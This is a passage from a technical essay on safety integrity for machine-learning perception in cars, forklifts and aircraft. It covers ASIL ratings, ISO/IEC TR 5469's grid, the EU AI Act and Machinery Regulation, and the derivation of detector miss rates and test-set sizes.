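4. **Level.** The sum is 7, which gives ASIL A.

If nobody in the car is watching the road, only the pedestrian can avoid the collision, by jumping aside, so controllability becomes C3 and the level rises to ASIL C. At 20 km/h the injuries are less severe, say S2, and the level drops to QM if a driver is watching the road and ASIL B if not.

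Higher speed does not always raise the ASIL. On a motorway at 130 km/h, the collision would almost certainly be fatal (S3), but most drivers meet a pedestrian there less than once a year, so exposure is E1. Even a driver who is watching the road often could not stop in time, so controllability is C3 whether or not anyone is watching. The ratings sum to 7, which gives ASIL A.

### Rating braking for nothing

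Suppose the detector mistakes a shadow for a person and the car brakes as hard as it can, with another vehicle close behind. On a motorway at 130 km/h, a rear-end collision can throw either vehicle into other traffic, so severity is S3. If someone follows too closely for between 1% and 10% of the driving time, exposure is E3. The driver behind has no room to stop and the driver in front has no time to intervene, so controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 9, which is ASIL C. If the road is so busy that someone follows too closely for more than 10% of the time, exposure rises to E4 and the result is ASIL D.

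At 50 km/h the injuries are probably less severe, so the rating drops to S2 and ASIL B. At 20 km/h it drops to S1 and ASIL A. An attentive driver does not change any of these ratings, because the car has lost most of its speed before the driver can press the accelerator.

| Event | Situation | Driver watching | Nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Town, 20 km/h | QM | ASIL B |
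| Missed pedestrian | Town, 50 km/h | ASIL A | ASIL C |
| Missed pedestrian | Motorway, 130 km/h | ASIL A | ASIL A |
| Hard braking for nothing | Town, 20 km/h | ASIL A | ASIL A |
| Hard braking for nothing | Town, 50 km/h | ASIL B | ASIL B |
| Hard braking for nothing | Motorway, 130 km/h | ASIL C | ASIL C |

With a driver watching, at every speed, needless braking requires a higher integrity level than missing a pedestrian. A maker therefore has a reason to tune the detector to report a person only when the evidence is strong, although this makes it miss more pedestrians. Without a watching driver, missing a pedestrian requires the higher level in town, so the same tuning would be a mistake.

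*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. The paper rates the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high and its controllability as high, because the driver can brake. It rates needless braking as slightly less severe but hardly controllable. The rating for needless braking covers situations outside SMIRK's operational design domain, which has no other traffic and so no risk of a rear-end collision.

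The assumption about the driver has a large effect on the rating. The car that killed the pedestrian in Tempe had an operator who was supposed to be watching the road. Engineers who assumed the operator was attentive would have rated a missed pedestrian two levels lower than engineers who did not.

Manufacturers can also lower the required integrity level by limiting what the system can do. If the car can brake only gently, following drivers nearly always cope, and an attentive driver can override the braking. Rated S2 and C1, the motorway event drops from ASIL C to QM.

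*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assessed its first car that lets drivers look away from the road, gives a comparable example for steering. If a lane-keeping system yanks the wheel, the driver cannot control the car and the failure calls for ASIL D, but a simple limit on the steering force prevents this. Drivers can easily correct the weaker steering errors that remain, which are usually rated QM. ASIL D then applies to the limiter, which contains no learned parts, and the model that finds the lane has no safety requirements under ISO 26262.

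### What a level demands of a learned component

ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour for ASIL D and fewer than 10⁻⁷ for ASIL C, and recommends the ASIL C target for ASIL B. These targets apply to the computer that runs a person detector, but they do not cover people the detector misses when it has no fault.

With each step up in level, ISO 26262 also recommends more demanding methods for specifying, writing and testing software. For example, at the lower levels developers should show that their tests execute every statement in the program, and at ASIL D that the tests exercise every condition in its decisions. These coverage checks find forgotten branches in a braking controller. But a single image typically passes through almost all of a neural network's code, so a test with one picture can achieve nearly complete coverage while showing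 almost nothing about which people the network detects.

No level sets a minimum accuracy or a minimum *recall*, the share of people present that a detector finds. A system without faults could therefore meet the hardware targets of ISO 26262, follow its development methods, and still produce results like those of the reflective-clothing test.

Leaving recall unspecified is defensible, because the acceptable miss rate depends on how often people appear and on what else would prevent a collision. A detector backed by radar can be allowed to miss more people than one working alone. But the level also does not help a developer work out the acceptable rate. Pai finds the same gap in aviation, where current guidance does not explain how to derive a model's requirements from a probability limit.

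An example from Werling and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, the car ahead steers round it, and the automated car has to brake. Suppose this happens once every 50 hours, a car that does not react always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the maker allows this event to cause one death per billion hours, the highest acceptable probability of not reacting is

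$$p = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

or one failure in two million encounters. The ISO 26262 classes for the same event are S3, E2 and C3, which give only ASIL B. Werling and colleagues note that their figures are illustrative and that makers may not derive an ASIL from such a probability. Even so, the comparison is telling. One failure in two million encounters amounts to 10⁻⁸ per hour, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, the strictest industrial levels. ASIL B is the second lowest automotive level, and its recommended hardware limit is ten times looser. A supplier who took "ASIL B" to mean a moderately good detector would badly underestimate the task.

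Using several models does not reduce the formal requirement. ISO 26262 lets makers split a requirement between independent elements and give each a lower level, but only if each element could meet the requirement alone. Werling and colleagues use separate camera, radar and lidar channels, and the car brakes when two of them detect an obstacle. Since no channel is reliable enough by itself, all three keep ASIL B. This seems harsh, because the design is meant to allow each channel to be less reliable than the whole system.

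ISO/PAS 8800, the newer document on AI in vehicles, assumes that the maker has already translated the acceptable risk into performance targets for the AI component. Werling and colleagues also point out that it recommends the same methods at every integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D.

Developers therefore choose their own targets. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the detector has to reach 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres and may miss at most 7% within 50 metres. The developers took the 93% from an example in a published method for building safety cases, and checked in a feasibility analysis and system tests that it suited SMIRK. Earlier research inspired the limit on misses. The developers did not base either figure on how severe a collision would be, so the figures reflect what they considered workable more than what the hazard requires.

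Such targets can also be inconsistent with each other. Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for software that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The software must be right at least 99% of the time, make no more than one wrong classification in ten hours, and calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, there are 180,000 in ten hours, and an error rate of 1% would produce 1,800 wrong ones. The limit of one error would then make the 99% target redundant. The requirements are only a proof of concept, but they show that a percentage means little unless the developer states what it counts.

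### Components rated QM

When an event is rated QM, carmakers often treat the components behind it as irrelevant to safety and leave them out of further analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that this is a mistake for AI components, especially perception software.

The example is again the car that allows hands-off driving, in this case only on motorways. The car is on a road that runs close to a motorway and resembles one, and its perception software mistakes the road for the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

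Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues rate the unintended activation as S2, E2 and C2. The sum is 6, which gives QM. They add that the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is allowed. They then assess the same event under ISO 21448, this time without an exposure class, and check only whether severity and controllability are above zero. Both are, so the manufacturer has to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with the acceptance criterion. A component rated QM under ISO 26262 can therefore still be part of a hazard under ISO 21448.

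One argument for leaving QM components out of the analysis is that a driver who supervises the car can correct most errors, and the rating already accounts for how severe, rare and controllable the event is. Another is that analysts have limited time, and examining components that can do little harm leaves less time for components such as the brakes.

Werling and colleagues consider this division workable for systems that a driver supervises, where simple limits deal with the errors that would overwhelm the driver and the driver corrects the rest. For lane keeping, they suggest using ISO 21448 to set an acceptable rate of these remaining errors for the whole car, such as one failure in 1,000 hours, and checking it in road tests. They reject the division for cars that let drivers look away, because nobody is then ready to correct an error.

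Abbaspour and colleagues are right that an event rated QM can still cause harm. The rating means only that faults do not justify the special measures of ISO 26262, often because exposure is low. The event in the example would be rated ASIL A if roads like that one were common enough for E3.

Their example is weaker support for their broader demand that every AI perception component undergo a full ISO 21448 assessment. They assume, without calculating it, that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. The C2 rating also fits poorly with their observation that hands-off drivers may not know where the function is safe to use. If fewer than 90% of drivers would notice in time, controllability is C3 and the event is ASIL A. The example may therefore reflect an overly optimistic rating as much as a gap between the standards.

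They are also inconsistent about what triggers the extra analysis. Some passages require both severity and controllability to be above zero, while others require only one of them. The looser rule would include events that everyone can easily avoid, and it would apply to almost every component that affects driving.

A sensible compromise is to check the behaviour of the whole car under ISO 21448 even when the rating is QM, and to set requirements only for the components that can cause hazardous behaviour. In the example, that includes the software that identifies the road. Makers also have to repeat the check when a component is put to a new use. A lane detector may be QM while the driver holds the wheel, but if an update allows hands-off driving, the driver is slower to correct the detector's errors and the old rating no longer applies.

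## Classing AI components by use, by technology and in law

An integrity level specifies how dependable a safety function must be, but not whether anyone knows how to make a trained model that dependable. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety functions, addresses this with a grid that classifies AI components by the part they play in a safety function and by how well engineers can assure the technology with existing methods. European Union (EU) law also classifies AI components, mainly to decide which ones an outside body must examine before sale, but its classes do not correspond to those in the grid.

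### Usage levels and technology classes

The first axis of the grid has six *usage levels*.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | The person detector that stops the forklift |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make its decisions | A model that warns technicians of brake wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for something that decides automatically | A tool that writes the brake controller's code |
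| B2 | Used only in development, for something that decides nothing | A tool that drafts test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that affects how often the laser scanner has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A battery-life model on a separate computer |

The wording that separates B1 from B2 is imprecise. A strict reader could put both development tools in B1, because the brake controller makes decisions automatically regardless of which tool helped develop it.

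The second axis has three *technology classes*. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards cover only part of the work for class II, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Engineers cannot identify such requirements and methods for class III.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
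|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus requirements suited to the level | No sufficient methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The additional requirements for class II differ between levels, so a person detector needs a different set from a tool that drafts tests. The entry for class III describes the state of knowledge in 2024, when TR 5469 appeared. It leaves developers without a recognised route but does not amount to a ban. At level D the class makes no difference, because safety depends on keeping the AI separate from the safety function. This is also the only level at which an AI may keep learning in operation rather than only during development.

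Developers have to work out the class II requirements themselves for each of three stages: acquiring data, extracting knowledge from it (which includes training), and turning new inputs into outputs. At each stage they choose desirable properties, break them down into topics, pick methods and set acceptance criteria. For the forklift's detector, one property of the data might be that the images represent the warehouse, with lighting as a topic under it. The method could be to photograph workers in every aisle by day and by night, and the criterion could be a minimum number of images from the darkest aisles. The criteria also have to fit a general principle of acceptable risk, such as making the risk as low as reasonably practicable. TR 5469 gives no numbers for these criteria, so two developers could both follow it and accept very different detectors.

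The two axes are not fully independent, because class II depends on the *necessary* risk reduction. Suppose the available tests can show that a detector misses at most one worker in 100. That evidence is enough for class II if the stop has to prevent nine collisions in ten. If the stop has to prevent 9,999 in 10,000, the evidence is far from sufficient and the same detector belongs to class III. The class therefore applies to a technology in a particular use, and better test methods can change it.

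### One network, several classes

TR 5469 applies the classes to the elements of a component, and a neural network normally contains elements of more than one class. The table sorts the elements of the forklift's detector by class.

| Element | What it does | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation library | Multiplies pixel values by weights | I |
| Compiler | Translates the network into machine code | I |
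| Network structure | Fixes the order of the calculations | I |
| Learned weights | Determine which patterns count as a person | II or III |

A multiplication routine has an exact specification. For example, multiplying 0.2 by 0.5 must give 0.1, within a tiny rounding error. Nobody can specify what an individual weight in a neural network should be, so there is no correct value to compare it with.

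Learning alone does not push an element out of class I. Suppose developers fit a formula for the forklift's braking distance to measurements from test runs:

$$d = a + b\,m$$

Here *m* is the mass of the load, and the fitting program sets *a* and *b*, much as training sets the weights of a network. Physics also predicts that, at a fixed speed and braking force, the distance grows in proportion to the total mass, so an engineer can check both values against the weight of the forklift and the strength of its brakes. TR 5469 allows class I for learned parameters that engineers have analysed and verified in this way.

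One element can affect another. Engineers can review a compiler as ordinary software, but if it rounds the detector's weights to fewer digits, they still have to test the finished detector, as they would after any compression.

Sorting the elements into classes reduces the work, since established methods cover most of the code. It does not make the whole detector easier to trust, because a library with no faults can still compute a wrong result from class III weights.

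### Four components on the grid

The person detector that triggers the protective stop is at level A1, and its weights are in class II or III, depending on how much risk reduction the stop has to provide. The detector may not adjust its own weights on the warehouse floor, but its developers can collect images there, retrain it offline and assess the new version. If a laser scanner provides the required protection and the detector only slows the forklift early, the detector is at level C, which includes AI that provides additional risk reduction but whose failure is not critical.

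The brake-wear model is at level A2 because a technician decides what to do about its warnings. How much safety depends on the model can still vary greatly. Under IEC 62061, at least 60% of a single circuit's possible failures normally have to be harmless or detected. Suppose 40% of a brake circuit's failures are harmless and the model detects half of the rest. The share that is harmless or detected is then 70%, and the single circuit is acceptable. If the model really detects only a tenth of the rest, the share is 46% and the design no longer meets the condition, although the model does not control the brakes. TR 5469 notes that the evaluation depends on whether the diagnosis is critical to safety or makes only a minor contribution. If a warning also stopped the forklift automatically, the model would be at A1.

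A Level C component can have a larger effect than its position near the bottom of the grid suggests. Suppose an industrial centrifuge has a conventional *trip*, a device that cuts the motor when the rotor spins too fast. Without AI, the trip has to act once in ten years and fails one time in 100, so the rotor overspeeds unchecked about once in 1,000 years. The operator then installs a learned optimiser that runs the centrifuge closer to its limit, and the trip has to act twice a year. With the same trip, unchecked overspeed now happens about once in 50 years, 20 times as often. The engineers would also have to reassess the trip, because the industrial integrity levels use a different measure for functions needed more than once a year.

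The operator could try to move the optimiser to level D by adding a simple, separate rule that limits the speeds it can request. The rule would have to keep the trip from acting more often than it did before. Running the optimiser on its own computer would not be enough, because the optimiser affects the trip through the rotor.

A language model that drafts test cases for the brake controller is at B2 on the looser reading. It probably belongs in class III, since its weights are at least as hard to analyse as a detector's. Taken literally, the grid then provides no sufficient methods for letting the model suggest a test that an engineer will read, even though a trainee could freely suggest the same test. In practice, engineers can assure the tests instead of the tool by deriving the required tests from the specification under existing standards and using the model's drafts only as additions.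 A bad draft then wastes time but doesn't weaken the safety argument. If engineers start from the drafts, they can easily correct a wrong test but may not notice that one is missing.

### The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information and examples but no requirements that a developer could claim to meet. A joint group from the ISO/IEC AI committee and IEC's functional safety committee is preparing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, which can contain requirements. It began as a single document, and the catalogue entry for its first part says that part was registered as a separate project on 6 May 2024.

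The first part contains the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the entry for a German edition, states that developers should use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. The second part gives guidance and the third gives examples. Work was still at the drafting stage in 2026. According to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, the third part was a committee draft, and comments on it closed on 11 April 2026.

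The specification covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The larger change is legal and commercial, because a buyer can write a specification's requirements into a contract. None of the published scopes mentions usage levels or technology classes, so developers cannot yet assume that the specification will keep the grid.

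### Safety components and serious incidents in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on makers of *high-risk* systems. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if certain EU product laws cover the product and require a third party to assess it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, with effect from 27 July 2026 according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

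Under the amended definition, a *safety component* is a component of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The amendment adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the system's provider, is to prevent or mitigate such risks. It also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

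The words "failure or malfunctioning" again raise the disputed question of whether a wrong output from a fault-free network is a failure. The question does not arise for a person detector, because its purpose is to protect people. For AI with another purpose, a maker could argue that a network working as designed has not failed. The preamble of the Digital Omnibus supports the opposite view, since it lists poor robustness and accuracy among the AI risks that the Act addresses.

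The Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "incident" makes this definition broad enough to cover errors that occur without a fault, and "indirectly" can cover a motorcyclist who runs into a car that braked for no reason. The amendment did not change the definition. Under the Act as passed in 2024, providers of high-risk systems have to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died.

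The definition is based on harm, so it leaves out most of the errors an engineer would want to count. In the made-up warehouse, 49 out of 50 workers step aside in time, so if the detector misses 50 workers, regulators would learn of at most one on average. The other 49 misses are equally good evidence about the detector, but only the operator's own monitoring would record them.

The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A product type already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new rules unless its design changes significantly. This may give some makers a reason not to improve a weak detector, if retraining it would count as a significant change.

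### Machine-learning safety functions in machinery

Forklifts and centrifuges fall under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. The component must be intended for a safety function, and its failure must endanger people. The machine must be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place, and the component's maker must sell it separately. A detector that a supplier sells to forklift makers can therefore be a safety component, while an identical one that a forklift maker develops and builds into its own machines is only an embedded system of the machine.

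The regulation's list of products that need special assessment has two parts. Part A includes safety components and embedded systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Makers of Part A products must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), makers of Part B products may declare conformity themselves if they fully apply *harmonised standards*, which the EU has recognised for this purpose, and those standards cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise they too must involve a notified body.

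Most person detectors keep their weights fixed after training, and the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025), in an article promoting the testing company Intertek, argues that fixed models count too, because their behaviour arose from learning. Intertek benefits from that reading because it sells assessments, but there are good arguments for it. One ground for placing a category in Part A is uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment, which also applies to fixed networks. Also, if the term covered only models that keep learning after sale, the two machine-learning categories in Part A would consist largely of components that TR 5469 does not allow in a safety function.

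The European Union requires makers to assess hazards that they can foresee, when they put a machine on the market, as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. That wording fits a model that keeps changing better than a fixed one, but the text alone does not settle whether it also covers fixed models.

Whether fixed networks count as self-evolving matters most for detectors that forklift makers build in themselves. If fixed networks are not self-evolving, neither the forklift nor its built-in detector is on the lists, and the maker can assess the detector without outside help. A supplier who sells a detector separately needs a notified body on either reading, at least until harmonised standards cover its AI. The European Commission is preparing a guide that may clarify whether fixed networks are self-evolving, although it will not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide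 to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had provisionally published four chapters by 11 November 2026, but the editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

### What the July 2026 amendment did to machinery

Before the amendment, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, including the one that defines high-risk systems. The Commission now has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through secondary legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems on matters such as accuracy and robustness, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until harmonised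 standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those under the AI Act.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, concludes that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main technical framework for AI safety functions in machines. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls this change "so concerning" because workers can die if such AI fails. However, the amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so whether workers lose protection depends largely on rules the Commission has yet to finish.

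Two gaps are already visible. First, the list of provisions to carry over omits the Act's Article 26, whose duties for organisations using a high-risk system include assigning competent people to oversee it. Workplace safety law may cover some of these duties. Second, a system is high-risk only if it needs a third-party assessment, so the new requirements will not apply to the built-in forklift detector if it needs no such assessment.

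In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation has its own rules for control systems. A machine must not change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while it learns. Self-evolving machines must stay within their defined task and space, and makers must build them to record data on safety decisions and keep it for a year. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. No known person detector could guarantee this, but if makers cannot meet a requirement with the state of the art, they only have to come as close to it as possible.

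### An optimiser that the standard and the law class differently

The table compares the four examples under the standard and the two laws.

| Component | TR 5469 | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in person detector | A1, class II or III | Safety component | Part A if fixed networks count as self-evolving |
| Brake-wear model | A2, class depends on the model | Safety component if its purpose is to reduce a risk | Part A only if it also ensures a safety function and counts as self-evolving |
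| Centrifuge optimiser | C, probably class III | Not a safety component unless its failure endangers people | Neither part |
| Language model that drafts tests | B2, probably class III | Not a component of the product | Neither part |

TR 5469 and the AI Act can treat the centrifuge optimiser differently. Under TR 5469, its effect on the trip puts it at level C, and if it is a network that nobody can verify, no sufficient methods are known for it. Under the AI Act, the maker can argue that it is not a safety component because it serves solely to optimise performance. An inspector could object that its failure would endanger people, and the maker could reply that the trip would stop the rotor.

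If the law accepts that reply, it treats the optimiser as harmless even though the optimiser makes unchecked overspeed 20 times as frequent. If the law ignores the trip, almost every controller of a dangerous machine becomes a safety component, which the European Union evidently wanted to avoid. The Act has no middle category, like level C, for a component that is tolerable only while something else works. The Machinery Regulation still requires the maker of any machine to assess its risks, and that assessment should include how often the optimiser will trigger the trip.

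## Giving a learned component a failure probability

An engineer calculating how often the forklift's protective stop will fail can find failure rates for the relays and brakes, but usually not for the person detector. The calculation then omits what may be the most common cause of collisions. Engineers disagree about whether a trained network can have a failure probability at all, because it always gives the same output for the same image.

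### Fixed answers to random inputs

Most detectors have weights that stay fixed after training, so for any single image, the probability that the detector gives a wrong answer is either 0 or 1. *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, a web page by EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, but this description does not fit these detectors.

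Pai argues that such a network can still have a failure probability, because chance decides which images it receives. Let *X* be the set of all images the camera could deliver and Pr(*x*) the probability that image *x* occurs. The indicator **1**(*x*) is 1 if the network *f* answers *x* wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The failure probability is then the sum of the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong:

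$$\Pr\big(f(x) \neq y\big) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

A network's failure probability depends on how often each operating condition occurs. Suppose that a camera on a taxiing aircraft records a sign in only four conditions: clear daylight (70% of images), dusk (20%), rain (9%) and snow (1%). A network that misses the sign in all the rain and snow images, and in no others, has a failure probability of 10%. At an airport where 30% of the images show rain and none show snow, the same network has a failure probability of 30%.

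Nobody can calculate the sum for a real camera, which can produce too many different images to list, but developers can estimate it. Pai proves that, for a network that chooses between two answers, the failure probability equals the generalisation error if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The share of wrong answers on a representative test set therefore estimates the failure probability.

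### Why airborne software has no failure probability

For software, aircraft makers rely on development assurance instead of failure probabilities. Under DO-178C, the main guideline for airborne software, they give each program a *development assurance level*, which determines how rigorously its developers must look for and correct mistakes. Aviation's recommended practice for fault trees likewise includes hardware failures with known rates but leaves out mistakes in conventional software. The car industry has no better method, and according to Werling and colleagues, there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically.

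The formula for the network would also fit conventional software. The braking program that leaves out a trailer's weight fails on trips with a trailer, so its failure probability is roughly the share of such trips. But an engineer who knew about the mistake would fix it instead of recording how often it causes a failure. A failure probability for conventional software would therefore mostly have to cover undiscovered mistakes, which usually show up too rarely in tests for anyone to count them.

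A trained detector's errors differ in practice from ordinary software bugs. Developers know that the detector makes errors but cannot remove them one by one, and the errors are often frequent enough to count. If a detector misses one image in ten, a few thousand test images give a good estimate of its miss rate. This makes a failure probability more useful for a learned component than for ordinary software, although both are deterministic. The advantage shrinks as the detector improves, because a miss rate of one in a billion is as hard to measure as the failure rate caused by a rare software bug.

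Pai wants to keep the older approach and expects regulators to require both a development assurance level and a probability limit for learned components. In the fault tree, Pai enters the detector's misses as a separate event, labelled as insufficient performance, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai works through the calculation for the aircraft system that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs, which mark places the aircraft must not go, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. The system's alert must fail no more than 10⁻³ times per flight hour.

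A fault tree from an earlier study gives missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai assumes an average flight of four hours with two signs, and therefore halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The network has 12 images in which to find each sign, based on how fast the aircraft moves and how soon it can stop. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the brakes can slow the aircraft by 6 m/s². At top taxi speed, it covers about 46 metres before the pilot brakes and another 20 metres before it stops. If the detector first has to find the sign at 85 metres, about 19 metres remain, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. At ten images per second, that is enough time for 12 images.

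The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability *p*, the number of misses follows a *binomial distribution*, as the number of heads in 12 coin tosses does. The probability of missing the sign is

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

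The symbol in the large brackets is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images are misses. With *p* = 0.1, there are 792 ways to get exactly seven misses, each with a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, for a combined probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for eight or more misses bring the total to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The total reaches the target at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, which is a recall of at least 90%.

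The probability of missing a sign rises steeply with the share of images the network misses, so the margin is smaller than it looks. A network that misses 20% of images would miss about one sign in 260, nearly 20 times the target rate.

The confirmation rule also affects false alerts. The table shows the binomial formula's results for other rules, assuming that the network falsely detects a sign in 5% of images that contain none.

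| Detections needed in 12 images | Highest miss rate per image that meets the target | Chance of a false alert in 12 images without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 46% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 12% | 0.001% |
| 7 | 8% | 0.00005% |

If one detection were enough, a very poor network could meet the target for missed signs, but the crew would soon ignore its alerts because so many would be false. Pai has not yet included false detections in the method and concedes that the requirements are therefore too optimistic.

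The earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) used a less suitable distribution. It let the network miss 19% of images and required five detections. Under the binomial formula, these values give a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target that Pai uses.

One of the derived requirements is hard to reconcile with the others. It limits the share of missed images per sign to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. Three misses in 12 images exceed this limit, although the confirmation rule allows six. A network with a miss rate of exactly 10% would miss three or more images for one sign in nine. The limit makes more sense as a warning value for monitoring than as a condition for every approach to a sign.

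### The number of test images

Developers can only estimate the miss rate, so they need to know how many test images make the estimate good enough. Pai uses a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about how far an average over a sample can stray from the true average:

$$\eta \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here η is the number of test images, ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is the accepted probability that the gap is larger. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the critical one of 0.124. With δ = 0.001, the test needs 26,393 images. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%, and the binomial formula then gives about 1 × 10⁻⁴, half the target.

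The value of δ is a matter of judgement. Pai bases it on the order of magnitude of the safety target, but the target limits how often the crew gets no warning, while δ is the chance that the developers draw a wrong conclusion about the network from the test.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any distribution of images. Pai mentions a normal approximation as an alternative, which would require about 6,800 images. Either number applies only to independent images from a representative sample. The 12 images from one approach to a sign are not independent, so the developers would need about 26,000 separate approaches, or about 13,000 flights at two signs per flight.

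### Twelve images of the same sign

The same problem affects the binomial formula, which holds only if the 12 images are independent. They show the same sign in the same light within little more than a second, and Pai concedes that they are not independent. One cause in the scene can make the network miss the sign in two images, even though the network has no memory and so an earlier miss cannot cause a later one.

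Pai does not calculate how much this matters. As a made-up example, if wet snow covered the sign on one run in 500 and the network then missed it in all 12 images, these runs alone would give a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻³, ten times the target.

The network can still meet its requirement for single images. If it misses 9.8% of the images on all other runs, its overall miss rate is

$$0.002 \times 1 + 0.998 \times 0.098 \approx 0.0998$$

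which is below 0.1. To keep the system within its target, snow could cover the sign on no more than about one run in 6,700.

The test with 26,393 independent images would not reveal the problem. The network would miss roughly 2,600 of the images, and about 53 of these would show a snow-covered sign. Because each image comes from a different run, the developers would not find out that the network also misses the other 11 images of a snowy run.

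In general, a per-image miss rate of 10% only loosely constrains the system's failure probability. The network then misses 1.2 images per run on average. If the network never misses more than six images in one run, the system finds every sign. If its misses always come in groups of seven, the system misses the sign on 17% of runs. The failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is correct only if the misses are distributed across runs as they would be if they were independent.

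Pai replies that the binomial formula is for setting the requirements and must not be used to verify them. Developers have to test the finished component on realistic, correlated image sequences against every requirement, including the original target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. A test with enough complete runs would therefore expose the snow problem.

This is a good answer to the criticism that the method certifies unsafe systems. Pai goes further and argues that random behaviour lies between perfect and consistently wrong behaviour, so any network that meets the derived requirements also meets the target. That is true only because the target is one of those requirements. Meeting the per-image requirement alone does not guarantee meeting the target, as the snow example shows. The 10% figure gives the people who train the network a sensible goal, but a buyer who asks a supplier only for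 90% recall learns little about how often the crew will get no warning. Measuring that requires whole runs, and showing that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 takes many thousands of them.

### Putting shared causes into the calculation

The snow example gives snowy runs and other runs separate miss rates. Werling and colleagues do this systematically in BMW's safety framework. They also start from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, but they model the causes that several parts of the system share.

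They first show why a calculation from components is attractive. Three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. The sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. A sensor without a miss is not necessarily perfect, so Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probability from the number of misses *k* in *n* encounters as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

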